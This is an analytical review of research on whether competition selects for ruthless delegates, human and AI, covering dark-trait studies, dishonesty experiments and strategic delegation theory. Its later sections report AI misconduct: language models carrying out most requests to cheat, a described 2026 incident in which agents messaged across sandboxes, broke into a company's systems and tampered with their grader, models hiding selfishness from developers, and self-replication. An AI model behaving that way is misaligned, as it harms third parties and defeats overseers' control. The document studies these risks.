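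Studies of people who already hold the top job can give a different impression. Ellwood (2021), in *Narcissists make their way to CEO positions faster than their counterparts*, describes a study of Italian chief executives in which the more narcissistic ones had reached the position sooner. The sample contains no narcissists who tried and failed, so it can't show whether narcissism improves a person's chances of becoming chief executive. For example, a risky style could speed up the careers of those who succeed but end many other careers.

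### Who wants to lead

The power that Anderson's participants held after 14 years depended on both how hard they had tried to get it and how others had responded. Disagreeable participants ended up with no more power than their classmates, so if they wanted it more, they must have succeeded less often when they pursued it.

Du and colleagues (*Personality and Individual Differences*, 2026) measured seven narrow dark traits in 609 undergraduates and asked about their career interests two weeks later. They used network analysis, which maps how closely each pair of scores is related when all the other scores are held constant. An interest in leading and influencing people in business, politics or law was the main link between the dark traits and the career interests.

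According to Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident*, students' interest in leading was associated with narcissism and a cynical view of human nature. Meanness, the callous and hostile part of psychopathy, was associated with interest in technology and mechanical work, and boldness with interest in health care. So the students drawn to leadership were mainly those who wanted admiration or distrusted other people, and less clearly those who lacked empathy. Many of these students will end up in careers other than those that interested them.

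Larger samples suggest that the pattern varies by country. *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,409 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark. The researchers measured the tendency that all dark traits share, which is to put one's own interests above those of others, for instance by cheating or manipulating them. In the German samples, people high on this tendency were more interested in "enterprising" work, such as management and sales. There was no clear relationship in the American samples, and Danish data on occupations gave mixed results.

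Their most consistent finding was that people with darker personalities were less interested in social jobs such as teaching, nursing and therapy. The correlation was negative in every sample, ranging from −0.21 to −0.50. University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) adds that they were less likely to hold such jobs. Dark traits seem to steer people away from caring jobs more reliably than toward being in charge.

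### Dishonesty and the choice of public office

Questionnaires depend on selfish people admitting that they are selfish. Two groups of economists avoided this problem by giving students a chance to cheat for money and then asking where they wanted to work, but the two groups got opposite results.

For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the numbers, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest person is very unlikely to report mostly fives and sixes. About 34% of the students reported totals that only 1% of honest people would reach. Those who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. The test also seems to reflect dishonesty outside the experiment, since among 165 government nurses,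 those who reported above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

Hanna and Wang worried that India's competitive civil service exams might make things worse. In their model, a person applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A).

Here k is the government salary, which doesn't depend on ability, and f(A) is the private salary, which rises with ability A. Everything else the government job offers is g(P, C), which grows with the person's public spirit P and willingness to cheat C. Very able people give up a high private salary to work in government, so they will apply only if g is large. The most able applicants could therefore also be the most corrupt or the most public-spirited, and an exam that selects for ability would then select for those traits too. The data didn't support this, since cheating predicted interest in government jobs about equally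 well among more and less able students, possibly because able people also find the exams easier and so need less of a reward to take them.

The pattern is reversed in Denmark, which has one of the least corrupt governments in the world. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service in Denmark* (2015), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues gave a similar dice game to 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. These fields supply all of the country's top civil servants and about 40% of its members of parliament. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated about 10 percentage points less than the others. The more dishonest students gave less away in another game, cared more about salary, and were especially drawn to finance.

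Cheating rates in the Danish sample had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Picking the top 1% of candidates on a score that correlates at 0.1 with a trait also shifts the trait's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Who applies can therefore matter as much as highly selective competition among the applicants.

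The countries may differ because dishonest people go where dishonesty or self-interest pays best. In India, a government post can bring in bribes or a salary for work not done. In Denmark, the private sector pays more, so it attracts the people who care most about money. Two countries can't establish this, since the samples also differ in other ways, but the Danish researchers found further support when they asked students to choose between jobs at various imaginary salaries. The students who chose the public sector were less honest on average the more public jobs paid relative to private ones. At roughly the actual pay gap, those who preferred government work cheated 9 percentage points less, according to the American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019), which cautions that cutting officials' pay in poorer and more corrupt countries might not have the same effect.

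## Theory and experiments on hiring someone to act for you

An AI agent is more like a hired delegate, such as a lawyer acting for a client, than a candidate for a leadership position. If competition favors ruthless AI agents, a likely reason is that the people who choose delegates prefer ruthless ones. Economists have studied that choice for decades, first with mathematical models of firms and later with laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers hired one another.

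### Why an owner might appoint an aggressive manager

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that an owner can gain by hiring a manager whose goals differ from the owner's. Rivals who know that a stubborn or reckless person is making the decisions may back down where they would have stood firm against the owner. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, turned the idea into models of competing firms. In these models, which economists call models of strategic delegation, each owner first decides how to pay a manager. The managers see each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce or what price to charge.

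Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price starts at 12 above the cost of making a unit and falls by 1 for every unit that either firm puts on the market, so

profit = (12 − own output − rival's output) × own output.

A firm maximizes its profit by producing (12 − rival's output) / 2. Both firms do this when each produces 4. The price is then 4 above cost, so each firm earns 16.

One firm could do better if it could convince its rival that it would produce 6 no matter what. The rival would then do best to produce 3, the price would be 3 above cost, and the firms would earn 18 and 9. But announcing an output of 6 wouldn't be enough. If the rival cut back to 3, the firm's owner would do best to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, so the rival has no reason to believe the announcement.

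A manager who cares about sales as well as profit makes the threat believable. If the manager's pay rises with profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold, the manager's best output is (15 − rival's output) / 2. The rival sees the contract, works out what this manager will do, and cuts its own output. The manager's firm ends up producing 6 units and the rival 3.

The other owner can use the same trick. When both do, each settles on a bonus of 2.4 per unit.

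| Who has an aggressive manager | Outputs | Price above cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One firm | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both firms | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners would earn more if neither paid a bonus, but an owner who went back to an ordinary manager while the rival kept an aggressive one would earn even less, only 10.24. Buyers gain 14.08 from the lower prices and higher output, more than the 8.96 that the two firms lose together.

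The manager in this model is aggressive only in selling more than the owner's profit would justify, at a competing firm's expense. Nobody lies or breaks a rule. The argument extends to deception or threats only if a reputation for them makes others retreat in the same way. That might be true of a negotiator known for walking out of talks, but it is much less likely for a known liar, whom suppliers and customers would avoid.

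### Why owners who compete on price prefer gentler managers

Now suppose that the firms choose prices and sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of soft drink. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, used a case in which each firm sells

8 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price

and has no costs. A firm's most profitable price is then 4 + 0.4 × the rival's price. With ordinary managers both firms charge about 6.67 and earn 44.4.

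An aggressive manager who cut the price would provoke the rival into cutting its price too, and both firms would earn less. A manager who is reluctant to undercut the rival has the opposite effect. If one owner appoints a manager who charges 8.24, the rival raises its price to 7.29, and profit rises to 46.1 for the owner and 53.2 for the rival. When both owners choose their managers this way, each firm charges 12 and earns 67.2.

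The difference comes from how the rival reacts. In the quantity example, a firm that produces more leads its rival to produce less, while in the price example, a firm that cuts its price leads its rival to do the same. Sklivas concluded that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition, and firms that compete on price closer to collusion.

"Gentle" here means gentle toward the rival. Customers pay 80% more than they would with ordinary managers, even though nobody has signed an agreement to fix prices. An owner's ideal delegate can therefore be soft on competitors and hard on customers, so a single scale from kind to ruthless can't describe it. Real pricing software raises the same issue.

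Potters and Yang note a closely related result in research on evolution. Spiteful preferences can survive in the long run when an organism's or firm's success depends on interactions like the quantity game, while altruistic preferences can survive when it depends on interactions like the price game. How far competition rewards aggression therefore depends on the kind of competition, even leaving aside punishment and reputation.

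### What owners chose in the laboratory

Potters and Yang tested both predictions with 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each principal set a weight λ between 0 and 2, and the agent then earned

λ × own principal's profit + (1 − λ) × rival principal's profit.

At λ = 1 the agent wants what the principal wants. Above 1 the agent gains when the rival loses, and below 1 the agent also cares about the rival's profit. The agents saw both weights before choosing a number that worked like an output in one game and a price in the other. The instructions used neutral labels, so they didn't ask anyone to play a tough businessperson.

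| | Quantity game | Price game |
|---|---|---|
| Weight λ predicted by theory | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Share of choices above 1 | 74% | 60% |
| Principals' average profit | 64.5 | 44.6 |
| Profit predicted with ordinary agents | 73.5 | 44.4 |

The results of the quantity game matched the theory almost exactly, including the loss to both principals. The most common choice was the maximum, 2, at which an agent counts its own principal's profit twice and subtracts the rival's. In the price game, principals chose less aggressive agents than in the quantity game, as predicted. But on average they still chose aggressive ones, and missed the higher profits that gentler agents could have brought.

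Agents in the price game already cooperated, charging an average of 7.3 when their contracts made 6.6 the best choice, so principals had less need to encourage cooperation. Potters and Yang recalculated the best weights from the agents' actual behavior and got 1.10 for the price game and 1.16 for the quantity game. Principals chose weights above both figures, so they seem to have favored aggressive agents somewhat more than was good for them. Each game had only five separate sessions, which is little evidence for judging the size of that excess.

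An earlier experiment on the quantity game, reported in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004), had a very different result. In it, 72 students in Berlin played owners and managers over 15 simulated years. Each year the owners chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with a sales bonus. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus every time, but they chose it in only 18%, 16% and 27% of cases in the three versions of the experiment.

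The managers' behavior explains this. When only one of the two managers had a bonus, that manager was predicted to produce 28 and the other to cut back to 16. The ordinary managers, who had no bonus, didn't cut back that far, and the managers with a bonus produced less than predicted. In the version where the same firms met every year, total output in these cases averaged 47 instead of the predicted 44, which lowered the price for both firms. Given how the managers behaved, owners were right to avoid the aggressive contract. Potters and Yang interpret the ordinary managers' refusal to cut back as punishment. They saw some of it in their own experiment too, but too little to make hiring an aggressive delegate a clear mistake.

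An aggressive delegate therefore helps the person who hired them only if the other side gives way. People often refuse to, even when refusing leaves them worse off. Whether AI agents would give way or fight back could depend on how a developer trained them.

The theory also requires that rivals can see the delegate's incentives. Potters and Yang describe a study by Bloomfield that fits this condition. In concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, they tied executive pay to revenue more often, but only after a new rule made them disclose how they paid executives. A firm's instructions to its AI agent are usually private. A secret instruction to be aggressive can't frighten a rival in advance, although the rival may learn from experience how the agent behaves. With most AI agents, then, this reason to choose an aggressive delegate is probably weak.

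### Hiring agents to share money

Principals may have a simpler reason to hire ruthless delegates, which is to profit from acts they would be ashamed to carry out themselves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) tested this in three experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say.

Over repeated rounds, some principals made the decision themselves and others hired agents to make it. Agents received a fixed fee for each job, so they gained nothing directly by giving the recipient less. But principals could choose agents based on their past decisions, so an agent who gave away a lot of a principal's money risked losing work to one who gave away little.

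Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), a later study that reviews these experiments, points out that groups with and without agents looked much alike in the first five rounds. The recipients' share then drifted down as principals hired the more profitable agents more often. Repeated hiring and firing produced the selfish outcome, as having an intermediary made little difference on its own.

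Principals could pick an agent with a good record without asking anyone to be mean, and agents could regard their decisions as part of the job. A principal who would have felt bad about keeping all the money could get nearly the same result and feel very little responsibility for it.

This kind of contest can shift the average level of a trait much more than a leadership contest does. An agent's stinginess and the principal's earnings are almost the same thing here, so the correlation between them could approach 1. By the selection formula, choosing the most profitable tenth of agents could raise average stinginess by as much as 1.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for disagreeableness at the effect size Anderson and colleagues found.

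The experiments don't separate selection from incentives, however. A generous agent who lost customers could become less generous, and the principals would see the same result as if they had switched to a stingier agent. The recipient gets less either way, but if the agents only adapted to the job, we can't conclude that the principals selected the people with the most selfish dispositions.

### When the other side can refuse

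Suppliers and customers can usually protect themselves by turning down a bad deal, which recipients in a dictator game can't do. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and the responder can reject it, in which case both get nothing.

Even so, a delegate can help the proposer. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to delegate or chose to. The delegates had a direct incentive to get more for their proposers. Schelling's reason can't explain the gain, because the proposers were not using the delegate to commit to a tough offer. Huck and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that responders hesitate to reject an unfair offer when doing so would also cost the delegate money.

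Hiring a delegate could also reduce a responder's share. This happened when the other side couldn't observe the delegation, because people expected a delegate to accept worse offers.

Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, got the opposite result for proposers. Principals had to hire agents from a competitive market, as in the dictator experiments, but responders could reject the offers. The agents offered responders significantly more than principals did when bargaining for themselves. The team, which included Hamman and Weber from the dictator experiments, concluded that the responder's power to reject and the form of the agent's contract can both change the outcome. An agent who loses business when an offer is rejected may well be more careful than the principal.

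The 2022 study, in which agents had no stake in the result, found no evidence that acting through an intermediary made proposers more selfish toward the responder. The median proposer asked for an even split. When proposers set an upper or lower limit on the offer, agents adjusted their offers toward it, much as they did with a stated wish.

Competition among delegates pushes outcomes furthest toward selfishness when the third party can't refuse, and the evidence is mixed when the third party can. In business, some people affected by an agent could formally say no but effectively can't refuse, because they don't know that anything is wrong. A customer who never learns about a hidden defect, for example, can't take it into account when deciding whether to buy. A more direct test is how AI agents treat suppliers and rivals in simulated businesses.

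Potters and Yang also cite an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which people who left an unfair decision to a delegate could shift responsibility and avoid punishment. If that holds for AI agents, firms may find it safer to let an agent behave badly than to do so openly themselves.

### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask machines to do. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple computer program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

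| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Chose example data for training the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did nearly matched those from the first. About half chose to delegate with each method of giving instructions, so there was no sign that people sought out the vaguer methods to cheat.

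The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if 1, report 6" can't doubt what they are doing, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can. *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with members of the team, compares the two cases to telling someone how to lie on a tax form and telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way.

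The 15% figure probably makes the last step look too large. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. The training condition had three options, so random choice would have given 33%. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared how high the reported rolls were, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

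Firms usually instruct AI agents in words. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, close to the share who did so when writing exact rules. Whether they were writing to a person or an AI model made no clear difference. But these participants were explaining how to report die rolls, while a business owner who tells an agent only to increase profit is doing something closer to turning the dial.

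### How human and AI delegates responded

Köbis and colleagues then gave these instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later to three other language models. Human agents could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the principal intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Humans and models nearly always obeyed when a principal asked for honesty, but they differed when asked for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time.

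Another study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models may have complied less often in the tax game because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing.

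Even if principals ask for the same things, the choice of delegate matters, as a rough calculation shows. In the die game, 55 of the 390 instructions written for a machine, or 14%, requested full cheating. If AI agents obey 95% of those requests, about 13% of all delegated tasks end in full cheating. If human agents obey 40%, the upper end of their range, the share is under 6%. Delegation to machines could also become far more common than delegation to people, which would increase the number of dishonest acts even if the rate of dishonesty stayed the same.

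The researchers tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instructions. The flat ban at the end of the instructions worked best. In the die game, it was the only one of the six combinations that got mostly honest reports from all four models, although GPT-4 responded well to all six. A principal who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so someone else would have to insert it and know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

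All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The human figures come from a setting where cheating was worth a few cents and nobody could lose a job by refusing, so an employee under real pressure might comply more than these volunteers did.

The same models reported honestly when asked to, so cheating on request doesn't show that they have a general tendency to cheat. They were ruthless only in that they would deceive for a principal who wanted them to, but that may be all that matters to a third party who loses money. A firm that wants a dishonest delegate may not need to search for one if nearly every AI model on the market will cheat when told to.

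In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose among human and machine agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to selection among AI agents by their record, and its result agrees with what Hamman and colleagues found for human agents. But the study used only one task, with tiny stakes, in which dishonesty could only help the principal. Real firms also have to consider lawsuits, lost customers and the chance that a dishonest agent will deceive them too.

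After trying each option, 74% of participants in both the die game and the tax game said they would prefer to do such a task themselves in future rather than delegate it. This preference was strongest among those who had behaved honestly, so the people who keep delegating may be less honest than average.

### Why the experiments tell us little about power-seeking

None of these delegates could take power from a principal. Hamman's agents collected a fixed fee and could not keep the money they divided. The AI models in the die game only returned a list of numbers and had no access to passwords or a budget, so the game could not show whether a model would seek more control.

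Choosing delegates by their results gives some protection against agents that serve themselves, because taking money from the principal makes the results worse. It doesn't protect against an agent that gathers access or influence while still earning as much as its competitors. Principals in these experiments chose on results alone, so the experiments don't show whether they would have noticed such an agent.

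The theory of strategic delegation identifies one reason why an owner might give up control. In the quantity example, once the rival has cut its output to 3, the owner would like to overrule the aggressive manager, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. If the rival knows that the owner can do this, it has no reason to cut its output, so the aggressive manager is valuable only while the owner can't interfere. A firm might, for the same reason, want rivals to know that it can't easily stop or correct its AI agent. The agent would then gain independence without having sought it. The laboratory studies don't test whether owners would give up control for this reason, because their rules fixed each contract for several rounds or a simulated year, and the principals never had to decide whether to keep the power to intervene.

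## The argument that competition will breed selfish AI, and the replies

In the delegation experiments, principals chose among agents for a few rounds, and the next session began with new volunteers. People who fear that competition will make AI selfish are worried about a longer process, in which each generation of systems descends from the winners of the previous one.

### Three conditions for natural selection

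Hendrycks sets out the best-known version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they could apply to software.

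Hendrycks expects AI systems to differ because their users want different things. A company will adapt a general model to its own work, and an army will want something else. New models can easily resemble earlier ones because developers can copy a model outright, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. He sees the third condition in the market, where products that sell well attract investment and imitation while others disappear, as Internet Explorer did after people abandoned it for better browsers.

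Hendrycks justifies the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = (covariance of the trait with copies left ÷ average copies left) + average change during copying.

"Copies left" is the number of successors each individual has, and the last average weights individuals by that number. When choosers keep a fixed share of candidates and copy them equally, the first term is the correlation times the selection intensity, and it can be positive or negative. If selfish systems leave fewer copies, AI will become less selfish even though it meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that selfish systems will leave more copies.

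### Why Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again, so genes for killing cubs spread even though no lion intends this. The definition is very broad when applied to software. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, so even an honest, obedient accounting program could count as selfish.

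The main argument is that rules limit an agent's options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has all the same options and a few more, so it should do at least as well. But this holds only if everyone else treats the two agents alike. A supplier who can tell them apart may give credit to the law-abiding agent and demand payment in advance from the other, which makes obeying the law profitable. As in strategic delegation, a commitment that others can see may be worth more than having more options.

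Hendrycks also expects selection to favor systems that are hard to get rid of, since a firm is less likely to switch off an AI that has become part of its daily operations. Similarly, a system with more money and access can achieve more for its owner, who then has a reason to use it more widely. Both processes would leave AI systems with more influence, even if the systems didn't want anything.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and he cites the history of AI as evidence. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. Deep learning systems replaced such programs because they perform better, but engineers can't inspect them in the same way. This example shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems became more willing to harm anyone.

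Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions by verbal argument alone, when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models that could test the reasoning.

### Training that finds influence-seekers

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) how training a single model could select for power-seeking. Training tries out a vast number of ways of producing behavior and keeps those that score well. Some of them may happen to pursue influence. Once such a system understands its situation, it will also aim for good scores, because scoring well gets it deployed. Many different goals would lead a system to want influence, but few would match the one its developers intended, so a search guided only by scores might find influence-seekers more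 often than systems with the intended goal.

Christiano also saw a reason for hope in the fact that training changes a model gradually, so the model may already be doing roughly the right thing by the time it could seek influence effectively. But if it still misunderstands the goal in some way at that point, becoming a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as understanding the goal a little better. The argument shows that training could go wrong in this way, but not how often it does.

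A related worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, so models may learn to game the grading. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes something like this happening in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments, but the agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. They also found refusals, restraint and some help given for no benefit in return. The paper notes that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behavior.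 An agent that cheats a grader is pursuing a score, and it may or may not also want influence for its own sake.

### Breeding for obedience

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing.

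One reply is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI satisfies the minimal sense, which includes deliberate breeding. But the prediction of selfishness follows only from the second sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses. AI developers decide which models to build and release, and they have some idea of what their changes will do. They can also borrow a rival's innovation or redesign a system from scratch, whereas wild animals evolve mostly by small inherited steps.

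Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Their reply is therefore a good answer to fears of power-seeking, but it doesn't help when the people choosing the agents want ruthlessness, as when a customer picks an agent because it cheats suppliers.

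An intelligent AI might notice what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This objection is unconvincing, because selection always starts from existing differences, and Christiano describes how some influence-seeking could arise by chance. Their stronger objection is to ask how selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The answer depends on how well the developers' tests detect selfishness.

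*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason why selecting AI for usefulness would leave it without a drive to survive. Living things die unless they keep rebuilding themselves, so natural selection gave them internal guides, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that stops an animal from eating poisonous berries. A language model produces text for other people, takes its goals from their prompts, and needs no food. This explains why AI would not start out with a survival instinct, but people could still select for something similar by accident. For example, a firm that wants agents to finish week-long jobs might keep the ones that persist through every obstacle, and those could also be the hardest to interrupt.

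Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear in one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Blind selection could then favor the most selfish ones.

### How close AI is to going feral

In 2026 PNAS published an exchange on this danger. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and colleagues think AI is closer to the ecosystem scenario. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them.

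Müller and colleagues argue that farmers select animals for traits such as fur color or milk yield, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas people select AI for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The chess example is limited evidence, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an AI agent can send messages, write programs and spend money.

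They also disagree about what happens when nobody directs the breeding. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and modify them. Users may then select for virality or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to the way medieval farmers bred many varieties of crops without central direction, and suggests that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. But different aims protect third parties only if they lead to different behavior. Firms that sell very different products may all want an agent that gets lower prices from suppliers, and if lying achieves that, they could all end up with agents that lie.

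Boudry expects deception to count against an AI system, because developers retrain models that deceive. Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and says that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update supports the point about retraining, but the later claim is too strong, because selection favored the flattery until people noticed it.

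*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding itself can go wrong. People can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. However, a flaw in a popular model exists in every copy, unlike one dog's tendency to attack. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a million customers could run 100,000 tasks in a morning.

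Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, and expects a long contest with defenders, as with computer viruses.

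Despite these differences, both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller's team called for complete and centralized human control of AI reproduction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds.

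### Why repeated copying differs from a promotion

Even without going feral, a population of agents can change a great deal if people copy the winners again and again. Suppose that ruthlessness correlates at only 0.07 with an agent's score, the figure assumed earlier for psychopathy and success among leaders. If an owner keeps the better half of the agents each round, the selection intensity is 0.8, so

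shift per round = 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.056 standard deviations

shift after 20 rounds = 20 × 0.056 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

About 19% of the agents would then be more than two standard deviations above the original average, up from 2.3%. By comparison, picking the top 1% of human candidates once, with the same correlation, shifts the average by 0.19 standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that copies inherit the trait fully. If only half of each round's gain carried over, the total would be about 0.56. Something must also keep creating differences between agents, such as the altered prompts in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. Otherwise the agents all become alike, and selection can no longer change the trait.

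A company can't fill its positions with copies of its best managers. If it halved a fixed group of people 20 times, it would have to start with about a million candidates to end with one winner, whose successor would again come from the ordinary pool.

In a small population, luck can hide the trend. If the owner keeps 10 of 20 agents each round, chance alone would typically move the average up or down by about one standard deviation over 20 rounds. With 2,000 agents, the shift would be only about 0.1 standard deviations. A single small experiment could easily suggest that competition breeds ruthlessness when it doesn't, or miss the effect when it does.

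Repetition can also make agents kinder. If owners check conduct carefully enough to change the correlation from 0.07 to −0.07, 20 rounds of selection make the average agent 1.1 standard deviations less ruthless. A weak check in every round may therefore do more good than a strict check applied once.

### Hens chosen by the cage

The result also depends on whether people score individuals or groups. When egg producers kept several hens in a cage, a hen might lay more than her cagemates partly because she pecked them and drove them away from food. Breeding from the best individual layers can therefore make a flock more aggressive, and it may then lay fewer eggs.

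In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, caged hens that shared a father together and chose which families to breed according to how each group performed. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. During the experiment, average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, although the survivors also laid more often.

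Such a large drop in deaths within one generation might partly reflect differences between years. But some drop would be expected, because a bully's victims counted against her family's total. Selecting groups also worked well because the hens in a cage were related, so choosing a peaceful cage meant choosing genes that its hens shared. Copies of one AI agent are more alike than sister hens are, so an owner who scores teams of copies by their joint results might discourage sabotage among them even more effectively.

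Muir's method protected only the hens inside the cage. If an owner selects teams of agents by profit, agents that cheat their teammates will do badly, but teams that cheat suppliers may do very well. To protect suppliers too, the owner would have to score teams partly on what happens to suppliers.

### A model in which all copies face the same risk

Brennan and colleagues have built a formal model of selection among agents, of the sort requested on Marginal Revolution. Each agent chooses between a task action, which completes its job, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant asked to share a confidential document could send it (the task action) or withhold it (the conduct action). In each generation, people or an automated scorer reward one action, and only agents that took it leave copies.

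In the main example, the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. A single agent does best by always completing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But every copy faces the same situation at once, so if they all always complete the task, the first generation that rewards conduct wipes them out. On average, this happens in the fifth generation.

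The copies do best as a group if some of them follow the rule. If a share f takes the task action and each successful agent leaves m copies, the population grows by a factor of m × f when the environment rewards the task and by m × (1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth factor is therefore

m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2,

which is highest at f = 0.8. The table shows what happens when m is 2.

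| Share of copies taking the task action | Chance that one copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 (dies out) |

At 99%, each copy is more likely to succeed than at 80%, but the population shrinks. Where people never reward the task action, its best share is zero.

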